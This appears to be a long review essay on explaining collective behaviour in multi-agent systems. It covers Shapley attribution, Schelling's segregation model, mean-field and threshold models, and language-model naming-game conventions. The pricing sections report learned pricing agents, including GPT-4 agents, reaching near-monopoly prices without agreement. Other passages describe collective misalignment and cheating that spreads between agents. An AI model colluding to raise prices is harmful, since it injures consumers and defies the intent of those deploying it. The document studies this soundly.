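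These results are good for teams of this size. In the large battle, EMAI picked out the marines on the flanks, which were spreading out to half-surround the enemy, a move that a viewer could easily have missed. The ratio may be lower among the 27 marines partly because they are identical. In a user study with 36 people, 75% found EMAI's explanations closer to their intuition and 58% found them helpful for spotting flaws in a strategy, but the study collected opinions and did not test understanding. Chen and colleagues leave large swarms of drones to future work.

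Other methods avoid rerunning the system, such as having a language model search the logs for the responsible agent. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) computes each agent's share of the credit from what the agents produced in a single run, and compares these shares with classical Shapley values for three agents answering medical questions. The researchers built this workflow so that the agents solve separate subproblems and don't interact, as their theorem requires, and contributions are easiest to separate under those conditions.

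### A blown fuse

Suppose 256 identical warehouse robots all start charging at six o'clock, and a fuse blows if at least 200 charge at once. Because the robots are identical and their shares must add up to one, each robot's Shapley value is exactly 1/256, with no computation needed. Removing any one robot leaves 255 charging, so the fuse still blows, and one-at-a-time removal gives every robot a score of zero. A set of trained masking agents could keep 56 robots off the chargers without changing the outcome, so it might rate those 56 as unimportant and the other 200 as important, although all of them are the same.

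The Shapley values don't even depend on how many robots it takes to blow the fuse:

| Robots needed to blow the fuse | Shapley value of each robot | Effect of removing one robot | Robots to hold back to save the fuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/256 | none | 256 |
| 200 | 1/256 | none | 57 |
| 256 | 1/256 | fuse survives | 1 |

The attribution is the same whether the threshold is 1, where any robot could blow the fuse by itself, or 256, where any robot could keep it from blowing. A person trying to prevent the next failure would treat these situations very differently.

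An investigator who didn't know that the robots were identical would have to estimate their shares by sampling orders of arrival. In each order, the 200th robot to arrive blows the fuse, and each robot has a 1/256 chance of being the 200th. After m orders, the standard error of a robot's estimated share is √(255/m) times the share itself. Reducing the error to 10% of the share takes about 25,000 orders, which is more than six million runs if the investigator measures the result after every arrival.

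With 1,000 orders, the error is about 50%. About five robots would never come 200th, so they would get a share of zero, while about a dozen would get more than twice their true share. A developer who saw these shares might well investigate that dozen. Sampling is less of a problem when each agent changes the result gradually, but failures often involve thresholds.

Even shares that correctly measured each robot's contribution would not explain why the fuse blew. Perhaps all the robots started work at the same time with full batteries, and their shared policy sends them to charge when the battery falls to 20%, so they all go to charge together. Staggering the start times would then keep the fuse from blowing without removing any robots. Attribution can't find this cause because it compares agents with one another, and all 256 have the same policy and start time.

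### Groups and unusual agents

A defender of attribution could reply that nobody wants 256 separate shares. A warehouse manager would ask about fleets, roles, or the few robots that behave differently from the rest. These questions also take less computation to answer, since ten groups form only 1,024 coalitions.

Dividing blame among groups of robots does help in the fuse example. Suppose 156 of the robots make deliveries and 100 clean the floor. Neither fleet could blow the fuse alone, so each gets half the blame, and rescheduling either would prevent the failure. But if the manager groups the same robots by manufacturer, 210 from one and 46 from another, the larger group gets all the blame. Both answers are correct, so someone has to choose the grouping, and a useful choice requires some idea of what might have gone wrong.

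Attribution is better at finding an unusual agent. If one robot has a faulty charger and draws as much power as 100 others, its share of the blame is 39%, while each of the rest gets about 0.24%. About 160 orderings of the robots are enough to estimate that 39% to within 10%. However, repairing the charger would not have kept the fuse from blowing, because the 255 healthy robots are enough to blow it.

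Tang and colleagues provide evidence that a few agents often matter most. They measure concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when all agents have equal shares and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. In the simulated economies and markets, it averaged between 0.43 and 0.61, depending on the language model. Ten agents would have an index of 0.45 if three of them carried three-quarters of the total. Tests that replaced actions supported the calculated shares. With GPT-4o mini in the economy, replacing the ten highest-ranked actions cut the risk by 45%, compared with 8% for random actions. The method worked less well with Qwen-Plus, where replacing the top three actions raised the risk by 32%.

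Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. This seems too strong for the social network, where the index was only 0.33 to 0.40. Twenty agents whose shares rose in equal steps from 1 to 20 would have an index of 0.32.

The pattern also weakens in the one comparison that reaches a larger population. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) tests what happens when the five highest-ranked agents switch to neutral behaviour. In an economy of ten agents, this reduced the risk by 76%, compared with 40% for five random agents. In a social simulation of 1,000 agents, it reduced the risk by 1.5%, compared with 0.2%. The ranking still worked much better than chance, but the top five agents accounted for very little of the risk in the larger population. The simulations differ, and five agents are half of one population and 0.5% of the other,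 so the gap between 76% and 1.5% can't be attributed to scale alone.

The same paper attributes activity on the social network Bluesky to 1,671,587 users without rerunning anything. The calculation takes about nine milliseconds for a million users. The researchers write the collective outcome as a smooth formula over the users' recorded features. They then increase all the features together from zero to their actual values and add up how much each user's features change the result along the way. Each user's total is their Aumann–Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for very large groups. An abrupt threshold like the fuse's has to be replaced with a smooth curve first.

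For discussion of one technology topic, the 1% of users with the most followers received 3.7% of the credit, the next 9% received 19.9%, and the remaining 90% received 76.4%. The formula for a topic's "heat" multiplies three averages, based on users' followers, their posts on the topic and the replies they received. Exactly a third of the credit therefore goes to users according to the logarithm of their follower counts, even if they never mentioned the topic. The shares explain the formula's value, not why the discussion spread. According to the paper, a large share is "not a claim of counterfactual causation".

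Group shares measured in a small test can also mislead. When the researchers drew 100 users from the most visible 5%, as they believe small studies often do, the top two groups' combined share rose from 24% to 48%. A role that looks dominant in a small test may therefore matter much less in the full population. Random samples of 100 instead understated the share of the top 1% of users, putting it at only 0.8%.

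### What it means to remove an agent

Shapley's theory assumes that a player can be absent, but a robot usually can't be removed from a simulation, so the researcher has to decide what it does instead. This choice can change the computed shares substantially. In the apple game, shares computed with idle substitutes differed from shares computed with copied actions by an average of 73 reward units, nearly as much as an equal share of the team's reward (75 of 450). Heuillet and colleagues attribute the gap to substitutes that keep moving and damage the game, for example by stripping apple trees bare, and they recommend idle substitutes. But an idle robot can still block a corridor, which Mahjoub and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

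A deeper difficulty is that the remaining agents learned their policies with the missing agent present. If the flying robot is absent, a ground robot trained to wait for it beside the victim may wait for the whole episode and never clear the obstacle. The low result makes the flying robot look essential to both tasks, even though ground robots trained without it might have gone straight to the obstacle. The calculation measures how much worse the team would do if the flying robot suddenly broke down, which is useful for planning repairs, but it doesn't measure how well a team designed without that robot would do. To measure that, researchers would have to train a separate team for every possible coalition, or 31 teams for five agents.

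This problem especially affects the Shapley value. It treats an agent as equally likely to join the team at any position, so with twenty agents, half the weight goes to coalitions missing at least ten of the others. The team has probably never trained with so many agents missing. Removing one agent at a time stays close to the situation the team was trained for, which is a reason to prefer it apart from the computation it saves.

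Language-model agents are easier to remove from a system, but they often have several jobs. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), models of different sizes bid for tasks, judge one another's bids and contribute to a shared memory. When the researchers removed a model, they removed it from all these roles at once. The smallest model rarely won coding tasks, but it had a relatively high Shapley value on them because its judgements and memories helped the other models. Someone deciding whether to let it keep bidding would need to test the system with it removed from the bidding alone.

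The best way to remove an agent therefore depends on what the user plans to do with the answer. *Agents that Matter* (2026) tested this for developers who want to know which agents' instructions to improve. Ranking agents by the effect of deleting them helped somewhat, but ranking them by the effect of improving their instructions led to better results, however many agents the developers changed. For this purpose, testing one agent at a time gave similar rankings to the Shapley value and used 79% fewer tokens, the units of text that language models process.

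## Collective patterns that no agent intends

No warehouse robot aimed to blow the fuse, but an engineer could have predicted the failure with simple arithmetic from one robot's charging rule, the shared start time and the number of robots. Many collective patterns can't be predicted so simply. A person can know every agent's rule exactly and still be unable to tell what the agents will do together, so explaining each agent may not explain the group's behavior.

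### Schelling's divided town

The standard example is a model of housing segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Blue and orange households live on a grid with a few empty squares, and each household has up to eight neighbours. Uri Wilensky wrote a widely used version for the NetLogo modelling software in 1997. In it, each household wants at least a certain share of its neighbours, say 30%, to have its own colour. A household that falls short moves to a random empty square, and moves again if it still falls short there.

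This is a mild demand, because a household with eight neighbours stays if at least three of them share its colour, even though that leaves it in the minority. If the two colours are equally common and randomly mixed, such a household has only a 14% chance (37/256) of having fewer than three neighbours of its own colour, so about 86% of these households would stay where they are.

But every move changes the neighbourhood for other households. Suppose a blue household has three blue neighbours and five orange ones. If one of the blue neighbours leaves, only two of the remaining seven are blue, or 29%, so the household leaves too. The neighbour that left first might settle next to an orange household with two orange neighbours and four blue ones. That household's share of orange neighbours falls from 33% to 29%, so it also leaves. One move can therefore lead households of both colours to move,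 and they stop only where enough of their neighbours share their colour. In Wilensky's version, where no household requires more than 30% of its neighbours to share its colour, the average share rises from about 50% to about 70%.

The preference doesn't make this outcome inevitable. If the two colours alternate as on a chequerboard, every household away from the edge has four neighbours of each colour, so none of those households wants to move. Stronger preferences don't always divide the town more. If households demand that 90% of their neighbours share their colour, almost no square satisfies them, so they keep moving and the town stays mixed.

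A one-sentence summary of a household's policy would be completely faithful and explain every move, but it would not mention segregation. A reader who compared the 30% rule with the 90% rule would probably guess wrong about which one divides the town. Attribution doesn't help either, because the households get equal shares of responsibility when the results are averaged over random starting positions, as the robots that blew the fuse did.

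### Deriving a pattern and growing it

In 1997, the philosopher Mark Bedau defined a pattern as weakly emergent if it follows from the rules of the parts and their circumstances but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. Under strong emergence, even complete knowledge of the parts would leave some powers of the whole unexplained. Schelling's town fits the weak definition because its final map follows entirely from the households' rules and starting positions, with no obvious shortcut for deriving it. The blown fuse was also unintended, but it isn't weakly emergent, because it can be predicted with arithmetic. Proving that no shortcut exists is hard, so in practice "weakly emergent" often means that nobody has found one.

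In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) say the minimum sign of emergence is a shorter description of the whole that still predicts what the system will do. Engineers, for example, can predict how water flows from its mass and pressure without tracking any molecules. This is compatible with Bedau's definition, which concerns how hard it is to get from the parts to the pattern, while Krakauer and colleagues focus on what someone can do with the pattern once they have it. They also say that a claim of emergence needs a local mechanism as well as a pattern, so a description of the whole can't replace the study of agents.

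Joshua Epstein, a pioneer of agent-based modelling, argued in 1999 that nobody has explained a social pattern until they have grown it, by giving simulated agents plausible rules and showing that the agents' interactions produce the pattern. He considered this necessary but not sufficient, because different rules can produce the same pattern. Officials who assigned houses by colour would also produce a divided map, so the map alone doesn't show which process created it.

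One objection is that a simulation can reproduce a pattern without anyone understanding it. In 2000, Ezequiel Di Paolo, Jason Noble and Seth Bullock called simulations "opaque thought experiments" because their results follow from their assumptions in ways the researcher can't see. If a simulation of the thousand-robot warehouse reproduces its afternoon slowdown, the manager still doesn't know what causes the slowdown in either the simulation or the real warehouse.

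The usual reply is that a researcher can experiment on the simulated town. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in two steps. Researchers first test whether simple local interactions are enough to produce a pattern, then disturb those interactions to find out which conditions drive it. This works well for Schelling's town. Two experiments, one that starts from a chequerboard and one in which households demand 90% similar neighbours, are enough to show that the division depends on the starting positions and on households being fairly easy to satisfy.

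The reply is convincing when a model has only a few settings to vary. Schelling's model has about four: the demand, the number of empty squares, the mix of colours and the starting map. A language-model agent's prompt can vary in countless ways, and small differences can matter. Najarro and colleagues therefore require that a result hold when incidental details change before anyone treats it as more than an artefact.

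### High prices without an agreement

Agents that learn their own rules can produce a pattern whose cause does not appear in the record. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. In each period, each program saw the previous period's two prices, chose one of 15 prices and received its own profit as a reward. With a unit cost of 1, ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.9.

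The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimated long-run profit for every price in every situation. They chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. They could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. In the main experiment of 1,000 sessions, they ended up with 85% of the extra profit that a monopolist would earn over competing firms.

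The programs might have kept prices high because they had failed to discover that undercutting a rival was profitable, not because they had learned to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues therefore trained programs that gave little weight to future profit, which makes cooperation pointless. With a low enough weight, the extra profit fell to 16%, and 12% could come from having to round the competitive price up to the nearest available one. So the programs could learn to compete when competing was their best option.

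The researchers could also read each program's entire policy, which lists a price for each of 225 situations. This was of limited use because the policies varied so much between sessions that averaging them gave an almost flat function with no recognisable pattern. Calvano and colleagues suggest studying the policies in the pairs that learned together, because each policy makes sense only in combination with the other program's.

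The researchers found the mechanism by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period and then letting both continue as they had learned. The other program responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this brief price war made the original cut unprofitable. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices below the forced price, which would be strange if the prices were only drifting back to a resting point.

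In 64% of sessions, both programs settled on constant prices. Applied to logs recorded after training in these sessions, the method of Boggess and colleagues would produce a model with a single state that repeats forever. The model would contain no price war, because neither program ever cuts its price. The price stays high because of what would happen after a cut, which no log of normal operation can show.

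Forcing a price cut is also easier to extend to more firms than reading the policies. Each program's table grows from 3,375 entries with two firms to about 760,000 with four, and would exceed eight trillion with ten. The number of runs needed to test every possible cut by one firm at a time grows only in proportion to the number of firms. However, Calvano and colleagues tested at most four firms in their standard market. The extra profit was 64% with three firms and 56% with four, although it rose to about 75% with three when the programs had more time to experiment.

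The explanation fits less well when firms come and go. When one firm randomly entered and left the market, the extra profit fell below 60%, and the price wars were mild enough that cutting prices was often profitable. Prices still stayed well above the competitive level. Someone who used the fixed market's price wars to explain these prices would be relying on a cause that had become much weaker.

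### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market, where they set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes for the next period. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or price wars.

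Prices again rose above the competitive level, within a few hundred periods rather than the hundreds of thousands that the Q-learning programs took. The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When the instructions repeatedly stressed profit, the two agents' combined profits came close to those of a monopolist. When the instructions said that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, prices and profits were lower. Agents given the profit instructions could also state this fact about undercutting when the researchers asked them. Fish and colleagues found that their main results also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

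One possible reason is that the agents were trying to avoid price wars. Of 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Agents with the profit instructions wrote about 60% of the 221. This evidence is weak because only about one sentence in 370 mentioned a price war, and it shows only a correlation.

Fish and colleagues used a method they call implantation to test directly whether an agent's plans affect its prices. They reset a finished session to an early period, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent set its price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose on average by about 5% of the markup that a monopolist would charge. Implanting sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes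 each time, which might have affected prices too, but that can't explain why the two kinds of sentences moved prices in opposite directions.

This is good evidence that worry about price wars helps keep prices high, but not that it is the main reason. The implanted sentences changed prices only slightly, and Fish and colleagues call the worry a contributing factor.

Implantation studies a single agent by changing its plans and observing its next price. It can show why an agent avoids cutting its price, but not whether the agent is right to worry about a price war. To find that out, the researchers had to examine how the two agents' prices moved together. Under the profit instructions, when a competitor's price was higher by 1 in one period, the agent's own price tended to be higher by 0.10 in the next. Under the undercutting instructions, the difference was only 0.02. Agents therefore tended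 to respond to a lower price by lowering their own, and did so more strongly under the instructions that led to more worry about price wars.

### A bias that appears after two conversations

Both pricing studies involve two to four agents, so even a small group can behave in ways that nobody intended. Researchers use the naming game to study how conventions form, and it lets them follow such a pattern from one agent to thousands.

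In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 language-model agents play the game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents picked a letter from the same list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and its prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a group. Nothing rewarded agreement across the group. Even so, all the agents were soon using the same letter, and groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

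Groups settled on some letters much more often than others. To find out why, the researchers reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, an agent running Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Yet groups of these agents were more likely to settle on M than Q.

The researchers found the source by giving a single agent each possible memory and recording its choices. After one encounter, the agent almost always repeated a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch. Across the possible memories, it still chose M an average of 48.7% of the time. After two encounters, the average rose to 56.3%.

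The bias is clearest in one pair of memories. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time, whereas an agent that treated the letters alike would have chosen Q 84.8% of the time. In a group, this bias gives M a small advantage, so agents match on M more often, and each match makes them more likely to choose M again.

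Flint Ashery and colleagues say that the collective bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents. This is true if the test is the usual one, which asks a fresh agent for its preference. But the method that located the bias also tested one agent at a time. The agent's policy already contained the bias, in situations that arise only after the agent has met others.

The group's convention can also change. The researchers added agents that always used the other letter and counted how many it took to convert everyone else. With one model, 2% of the group could overturn the weaker convention, while another model's stronger convention held until 67% of the group used the alternative.

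### Whether the models already knew the game

Some researchers doubt that these conventions are emergent. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may have read about such games in their training data and be reproducing the known outcome. They showed 14 models the rules and asked about them. Most models recognised a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer could predict that everyone would end up with the same choice. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that agreement is trivial when the simulation's rules favour the last word that matched.

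In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked the models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. In a two-player game, it makes sense to stick to the first letter that matches. If all 24 agents did this, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. They also argue that knowledge of the game can't explain why a small minority can overturn a convention, or why groups favour one letter when their members start out neutral.

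The reply is persuasive about the bias, since a textbook on coordination games gives no reason to prefer M to Q. It is less decisive about agreement in general, because the models may well have learned from their training data to repeat what works. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish physics, where complex patterns come from simple parts, from systems that learn, where much of the structure comes from outside through training. Schelling's households follow one simple rule, but a language model has been trained on a vast amount of human text. An experiment in which language models develop a convention can therefore show how their habits combine, but not where those habits came from.

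### What changes with the size of the group

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) simulates much larger groups using the probabilities of agents' word choices. With two words to choose from and a memory of up to five encounters, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word for each memory. They then ran the naming game from these probabilities without calling the model again. The results closely matched those of groups in which the model made every choice.

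The same table led to different outcomes in groups of different sizes. On its own, one Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In small groups, a word that happens to be popular early can take over within a few rounds, so the result depends largely on the agents' first choices. In larger groups, these chance differences average out, and the result depends on how agents respond to their memories. Above a certain size, the groups that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size was 2 agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another.

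A developer who tested 24 agents could see a mixture of outcomes that a population of 10,000 would never produce. The agents would follow the same policy in both cases, so a summary of that policy would not reveal the difference.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measures whether the agents' behaviour itself changes with group size. It uses two numbers to describe how agents respond to the balance of opinion in their group, one for the pull of the majority and one for the bias towards a particular opinion. For three models, as the group grew from 20 to 500 agents, the pull stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the bias tended to shrink. So even if agents respond in much the same way in a larger group, the group as a whole can behave differently.

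### The interactionist proposal

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, conclude from findings like these that studying single agents is not enough. They draw on a long debate in psychology about whether people's behaviour depends mostly on their character or on their situation. For language-model agents, character corresponds to what the model learned in training, and the situation includes its prompt, its history and the other agents. Ferrarotti and colleagues call for experiments that vary each separately to study how the two combine. They also call for causal methods that allow for agents influencing one another, measures of how information flows between agents, and a "sociology of machines".

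They claim that neither agents nor their environment can fully explain collective behaviour in isolation. A stronger version of their position would make interaction, rather than the agent, the basic unit of study. Their claim is supported by another result from Flint and colleagues, in which four models had nearly identical individual preferences between "her" and "his", yet groups settled on "her" for two of the models and on "his" for the other two.

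The opposing view, which fits well with Epstein's standard, is that an explanation needs only the agents' rules and the structure of their interactions. The best evidence for it comes from the same experiments, although Flint and colleagues don't argue for it. A table of one agent's choices, plus the rule that pairs agents at random, was enough to reproduce the behaviour of whole groups. Ferrarotti and colleagues' formal definition is also compatible with this view, because it describes a group with one function for how each agent responds to what it receives (an agent rule) and another for what the agents receive from each other (an interaction structure).

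The disagreement is therefore more about what researchers can learn by starting with the agents than about what groups are made of. A complete table was possible because the agents had only two words to choose from. With ten words and the same memory size, there would be about ten billion possible memories, and an agent that remembers free text has far more than anyone could list. Researchers would have to choose which memories to test, and they would need to watch a group to know which ones occur. For most real agents, the opposing view is probably right in principle but of limited practical use until someone has studied the interactions.

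Ferrarotti and colleagues point out that interaction changes the text in a language-model agent's context but not the underlying model, so behaviour that developed in a group may disappear when someone moves the agent elsewhere. An investigator who removes an agent from the group after an incident and tests it with a clean memory may therefore find nothing wrong with it.

### Questions for one agent and questions for the population

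The manager whose thousand robots slow down every afternoon can use methods that explain single agents to learn why a particular robot turned back at a crowded aisle, and whether it would have continued with one robot fewer ahead of it. She can also use them to find out whether one robot behaves differently from the others. They can even uncover a hidden tendency in the policy that all the robots share, provided she tests it in afternoon conditions and not only in those at the start of a shift. She needs these answers because fixing the slowdown will mean changing either a robot's rule or the conditions it works in.

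However, she can't use these methods to work out whether the slowdown would disappear with 800 robots, or whether making the robots more willing to change aisles would help or make things worse. Nor can she use them to work out how many robots would need a new rule before the rest changed their behaviour too, or how far a bad habit such as cheating would spread between agents. The answers depend on how the robots' responses build on one another, so she would have to run the whole population under different conditions or find a simpler description that still predicts its behaviour. One candidate is a mean-field description, in which each robot responds to the average behaviour of the robots it could meet. Flint and colleagues used one to correctly predict what large groups would do in the naming game, but it works less well for small groups, where a few chance choices early on can decide the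 outcome.

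## Describing groups and averages in place of individuals

The warehouse manager may not need to follow any particular robot to find out whether 800 robots would avoid the slowdown. Economists use unemployment and interest rates to predict recessions without tracking every person in the economy. Krakauer and colleagues give this as an example of a group description that works, though imperfectly. A mean-field description similarly replaces the many others that an agent meets with their average.

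### Replacing the neighbours with their average

During training, an agent often learns a value function, Q, which estimates the future reward from taking a given action in a given state. In a group of N agents, agent j's reward depends on everyone's actions, so the full function is Qʲ(s, a¹, …, aᴺ), where s is the state and aᵏ is agent k's action. If each agent has five possible actions, a table of this function needs 5ᴺ entries for every state.

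Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shrink the function in two steps:

Qʲ(s, a¹, …, aᴺ) ≈ (1/Nʲ) Σₖ Qʲ(s, aʲ, aᵏ) ≈ Qʲ(s, aʲ, āʲ)

The first step pairs agent j with each of its Nʲ neighbours in turn and averages the results. The second replaces the neighbours' individual actions with their average, āʲ, which lists the fraction of neighbours taking each action. If six of a robot's ten neighbours wait, three move north and one moves south, āʲ is 60% waiting, 30% north and 10% south.

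To justify the second step, Yang and colleagues write each neighbour's action as the average plus a deviation. The deviations add up to zero, so their direct effects cancel. The remaining error depends on the squares of the deviations and is small if the neighbours behave alike and the value changes smoothly with their actions.

The robot's network now needs ten numbers to describe the actions, five for its own action and five for the fractions of its neighbours taking each action. It needs the same ten whether it has ten neighbours or a thousand, so the function stops growing with N. This applies only to actions, and a state that lists every robot's position would still grow.

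In one test, traffic controllers each sent between zero and nine vehicles onto a main road, and the reward was highest when they sent about 445 in total. All six methods learned this task with 100 controllers, but only the two mean-field methods learned it with 500 or 1,000.

The neighbours have to be interchangeable, because swapping the actions of any two leaves the average unchanged. Suppose a ground robot in the search-and-rescue team has two teammates, a flying robot and another ground robot, and sees one attempting the rescue while the other waits. The first robot's help will complete the rescue if the flying robot is attempting it and achieve nothing if the other ground robot is, but the average is the same in both cases.

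Each neighbour's influence also has to be weak and separate from the others'. The first step assumes that the value of one neighbour's action does not depend on what other neighbours do, which is false for an obstacle that takes two robots to clear. A network could still learn from the fractions that one robot is not enough, but the derivation no longer guarantees that the approximation is good. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) explicitly makes a related assumption, that neighbours' choices are independent of one another given the population's average.

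*Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) describes how to train agents to steer what other agents eventually learn. One such agent among a thousand contributes only 0.1% of the average, even if it caused the other 999 to change. An explanation that reported only the average could therefore leave out the most influential agent. Kim and colleagues also use mean-field methods to train larger groups, so averaging and learned influence can work together in training.

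### What the average explains

In the naming game, Flint and colleagues describe a whole population with equations of this form:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the fraction of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The product xᵢxⱼ is the chance that two randomly chosen agents have those memories. The −xₖ term accounts for agents whose memory changes from k to something else. There is one equation for each of the 1,365 possible memories, whether the population has ten thousand agents or ten million.

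Setting every rate of change to zero gives the population's equilibria. In nearly all cases, the equilibria are complete agreement on one word or the other. The researchers then check whether a small disturbance to each equilibrium would grow or die out, which helps explain why large populations always settle on the same word.

The same approach can predict tipping points, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), the share measured in simulations approaches the mean-field prediction as the population grows. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) predicts how long language-model agents take to agree. If the agents stay similar, the time grows with the square of the population size, so doubling the population quadruples it. Simulated runs followed the predicted curve.

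These explanations describe fractions of the population and how those fractions change. They don't identify the agent that first used the winning word, the agents that passed it on, or the reasons any of them gave. The manager might learn from an equation that the slowdown begins at 850 robots, which would be enough to decide how many to run, but the equation would not help her find out which robot blocked an aisle on Tuesday.

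### One changed threshold

Sometimes an average doesn't even predict what the group will do. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) adapts an idea from Schelling's work on segregation to a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

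If the threshold of 1 becomes 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. A model that gave everyone the average threshold would predict no riot in either crowd, because nobody would start one.

Granovetter keeps the whole distribution of thresholds instead of the average. If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share of people with a threshold of x or less, then r(t+1) = F[r(t)]. This formula correctly gives 100 rioters for the first crowd and one for the second. It is still a group description, because it doesn't identify individuals or get longer as the crowd grows, so the error in this example comes from using the average as the summary.

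However, developers may have to know the distribution very precisely. Granovetter also considers thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation passes about 12.2, the final number of rioters jumps from about six to nearly 100. Few developers could measure their agents' thresholds that accurately.

Chance can make such precision less important. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people leave the riot and act against their thresholds, with an average error rate of 3%. Under the original rules, with the bell curve at its critical point, nearly everyone rioted in about a quarter of crowds of 100, and the other riots fizzled out. With the random errors, everyone joined within 25 steps. Crowds of 1,000 took about ten steps, while crowds of ten remained hard to predict.

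Language-model agents usually choose their words with some randomness, so large populations of them may be less fragile than Granovetter's original crowd. But the simulated people in Macy and Evtushenko's model make errors independently. Agents that run on the same language model may all misread a message in the same way, and those errors don't average out.

### Several types of agent

When agents differ in a few clear ways, researchers can keep a separate average for each type. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Poupart and colleagues, 2020) replaces Qʲ(s, aʲ, āʲ) with Qʲ(s, aʲ, ā₁ʲ, …, ā_Mʲ), which has one average for each of M types. If 156 delivery robots are all moving while 100 cleaning robots all wait, the overall average is 61% moving and 39% waiting, which describes neither fleet. Separate averages for the two fleets show exactly what every robot is doing.

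Subramanian and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the error is at most ½Lε. ε measures how far agents' actions are, on average, from the average action for their type, and L measures how sharply the value function can bend. Using more types lowers the bound. With one type per agent, the method recovers the exact function, but the computation again grows with the number of agents.

In tests of the method, four teams of 72 agents fought each other, with each team trained by a different algorithm. The team whose algorithm used several types won 60% of 1,000 games. When nobody knows the types in advance, a clustering program can sort agents by their recent actions, although it may sort some wrongly.

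A model that grouped people into a few types would not have predicted Granovetter's riot. If the people with thresholds 0 to 9 formed one type, their average threshold would be 4.5 in the first crowd and 4.6 in the second. With these averages, the model would still have nobody to start the riot.

For language-model agents, the obvious choice is one type for each underlying model. The equations for the naming game could be extended this way. Four models with 1,365 memories each would need 5,460 equations, however many agents there were. This seems promising, but Flint and colleagues did not test it, as every population in their study ran on a single model.

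Agents built on the same model can still behave differently if their instructions differ, as in the pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues. Combining four models with ten sets of instructions would give 40 types, before counting differences in memory and tools. Sorting agents by recent actions could also group them wrongly, because two agents that charge the same steady price may respond differently when a rival cuts its price.

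Averaging is harder still when agents write freely. *MF-LLM* (2025) applies the mean-field idea to simulated populations whose states and actions are unrestricted text. Text has no arithmetic average, so someone has to sort it into categories or summarise it first. If that step treats a threat and a polite request as the same kind of message, the group description can't show the difference.

### Who meets whom

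The basic mean-field equation assumes that any agent can meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption in the naming game with 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents, whose choices came from four language models. It compares fully mixed populations with networks in which agents had an average of four to nine neighbours.

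In 40 of 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs in every kind of network, so for these the simpler description is good enough to predict the winner. One exception was GPT-4o choosing between "she" and "he". Large mixed populations always settled on "she", but populations of 100,000 in which each agent had exactly four neighbours always settled on "he".

The network had a larger effect on how long agreement took and how easily it could be overturned. With four neighbours each, some populations took 12 times as long to agree. Passaro and colleagues then added agents that always used the losing word, and measured how many it took to convert a population of 10,000 in at least half of the runs. In the network with the most uneven connections, the median was 3% (about 300 agents) when these agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random,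 and 35% (about 3,500 agents) when they held the least-connected ones.

For most of the models, populations on networks were also easier to convert than fully mixed ones. A security team that relied on the fully mixed calculation could therefore overestimate how safe its population was.

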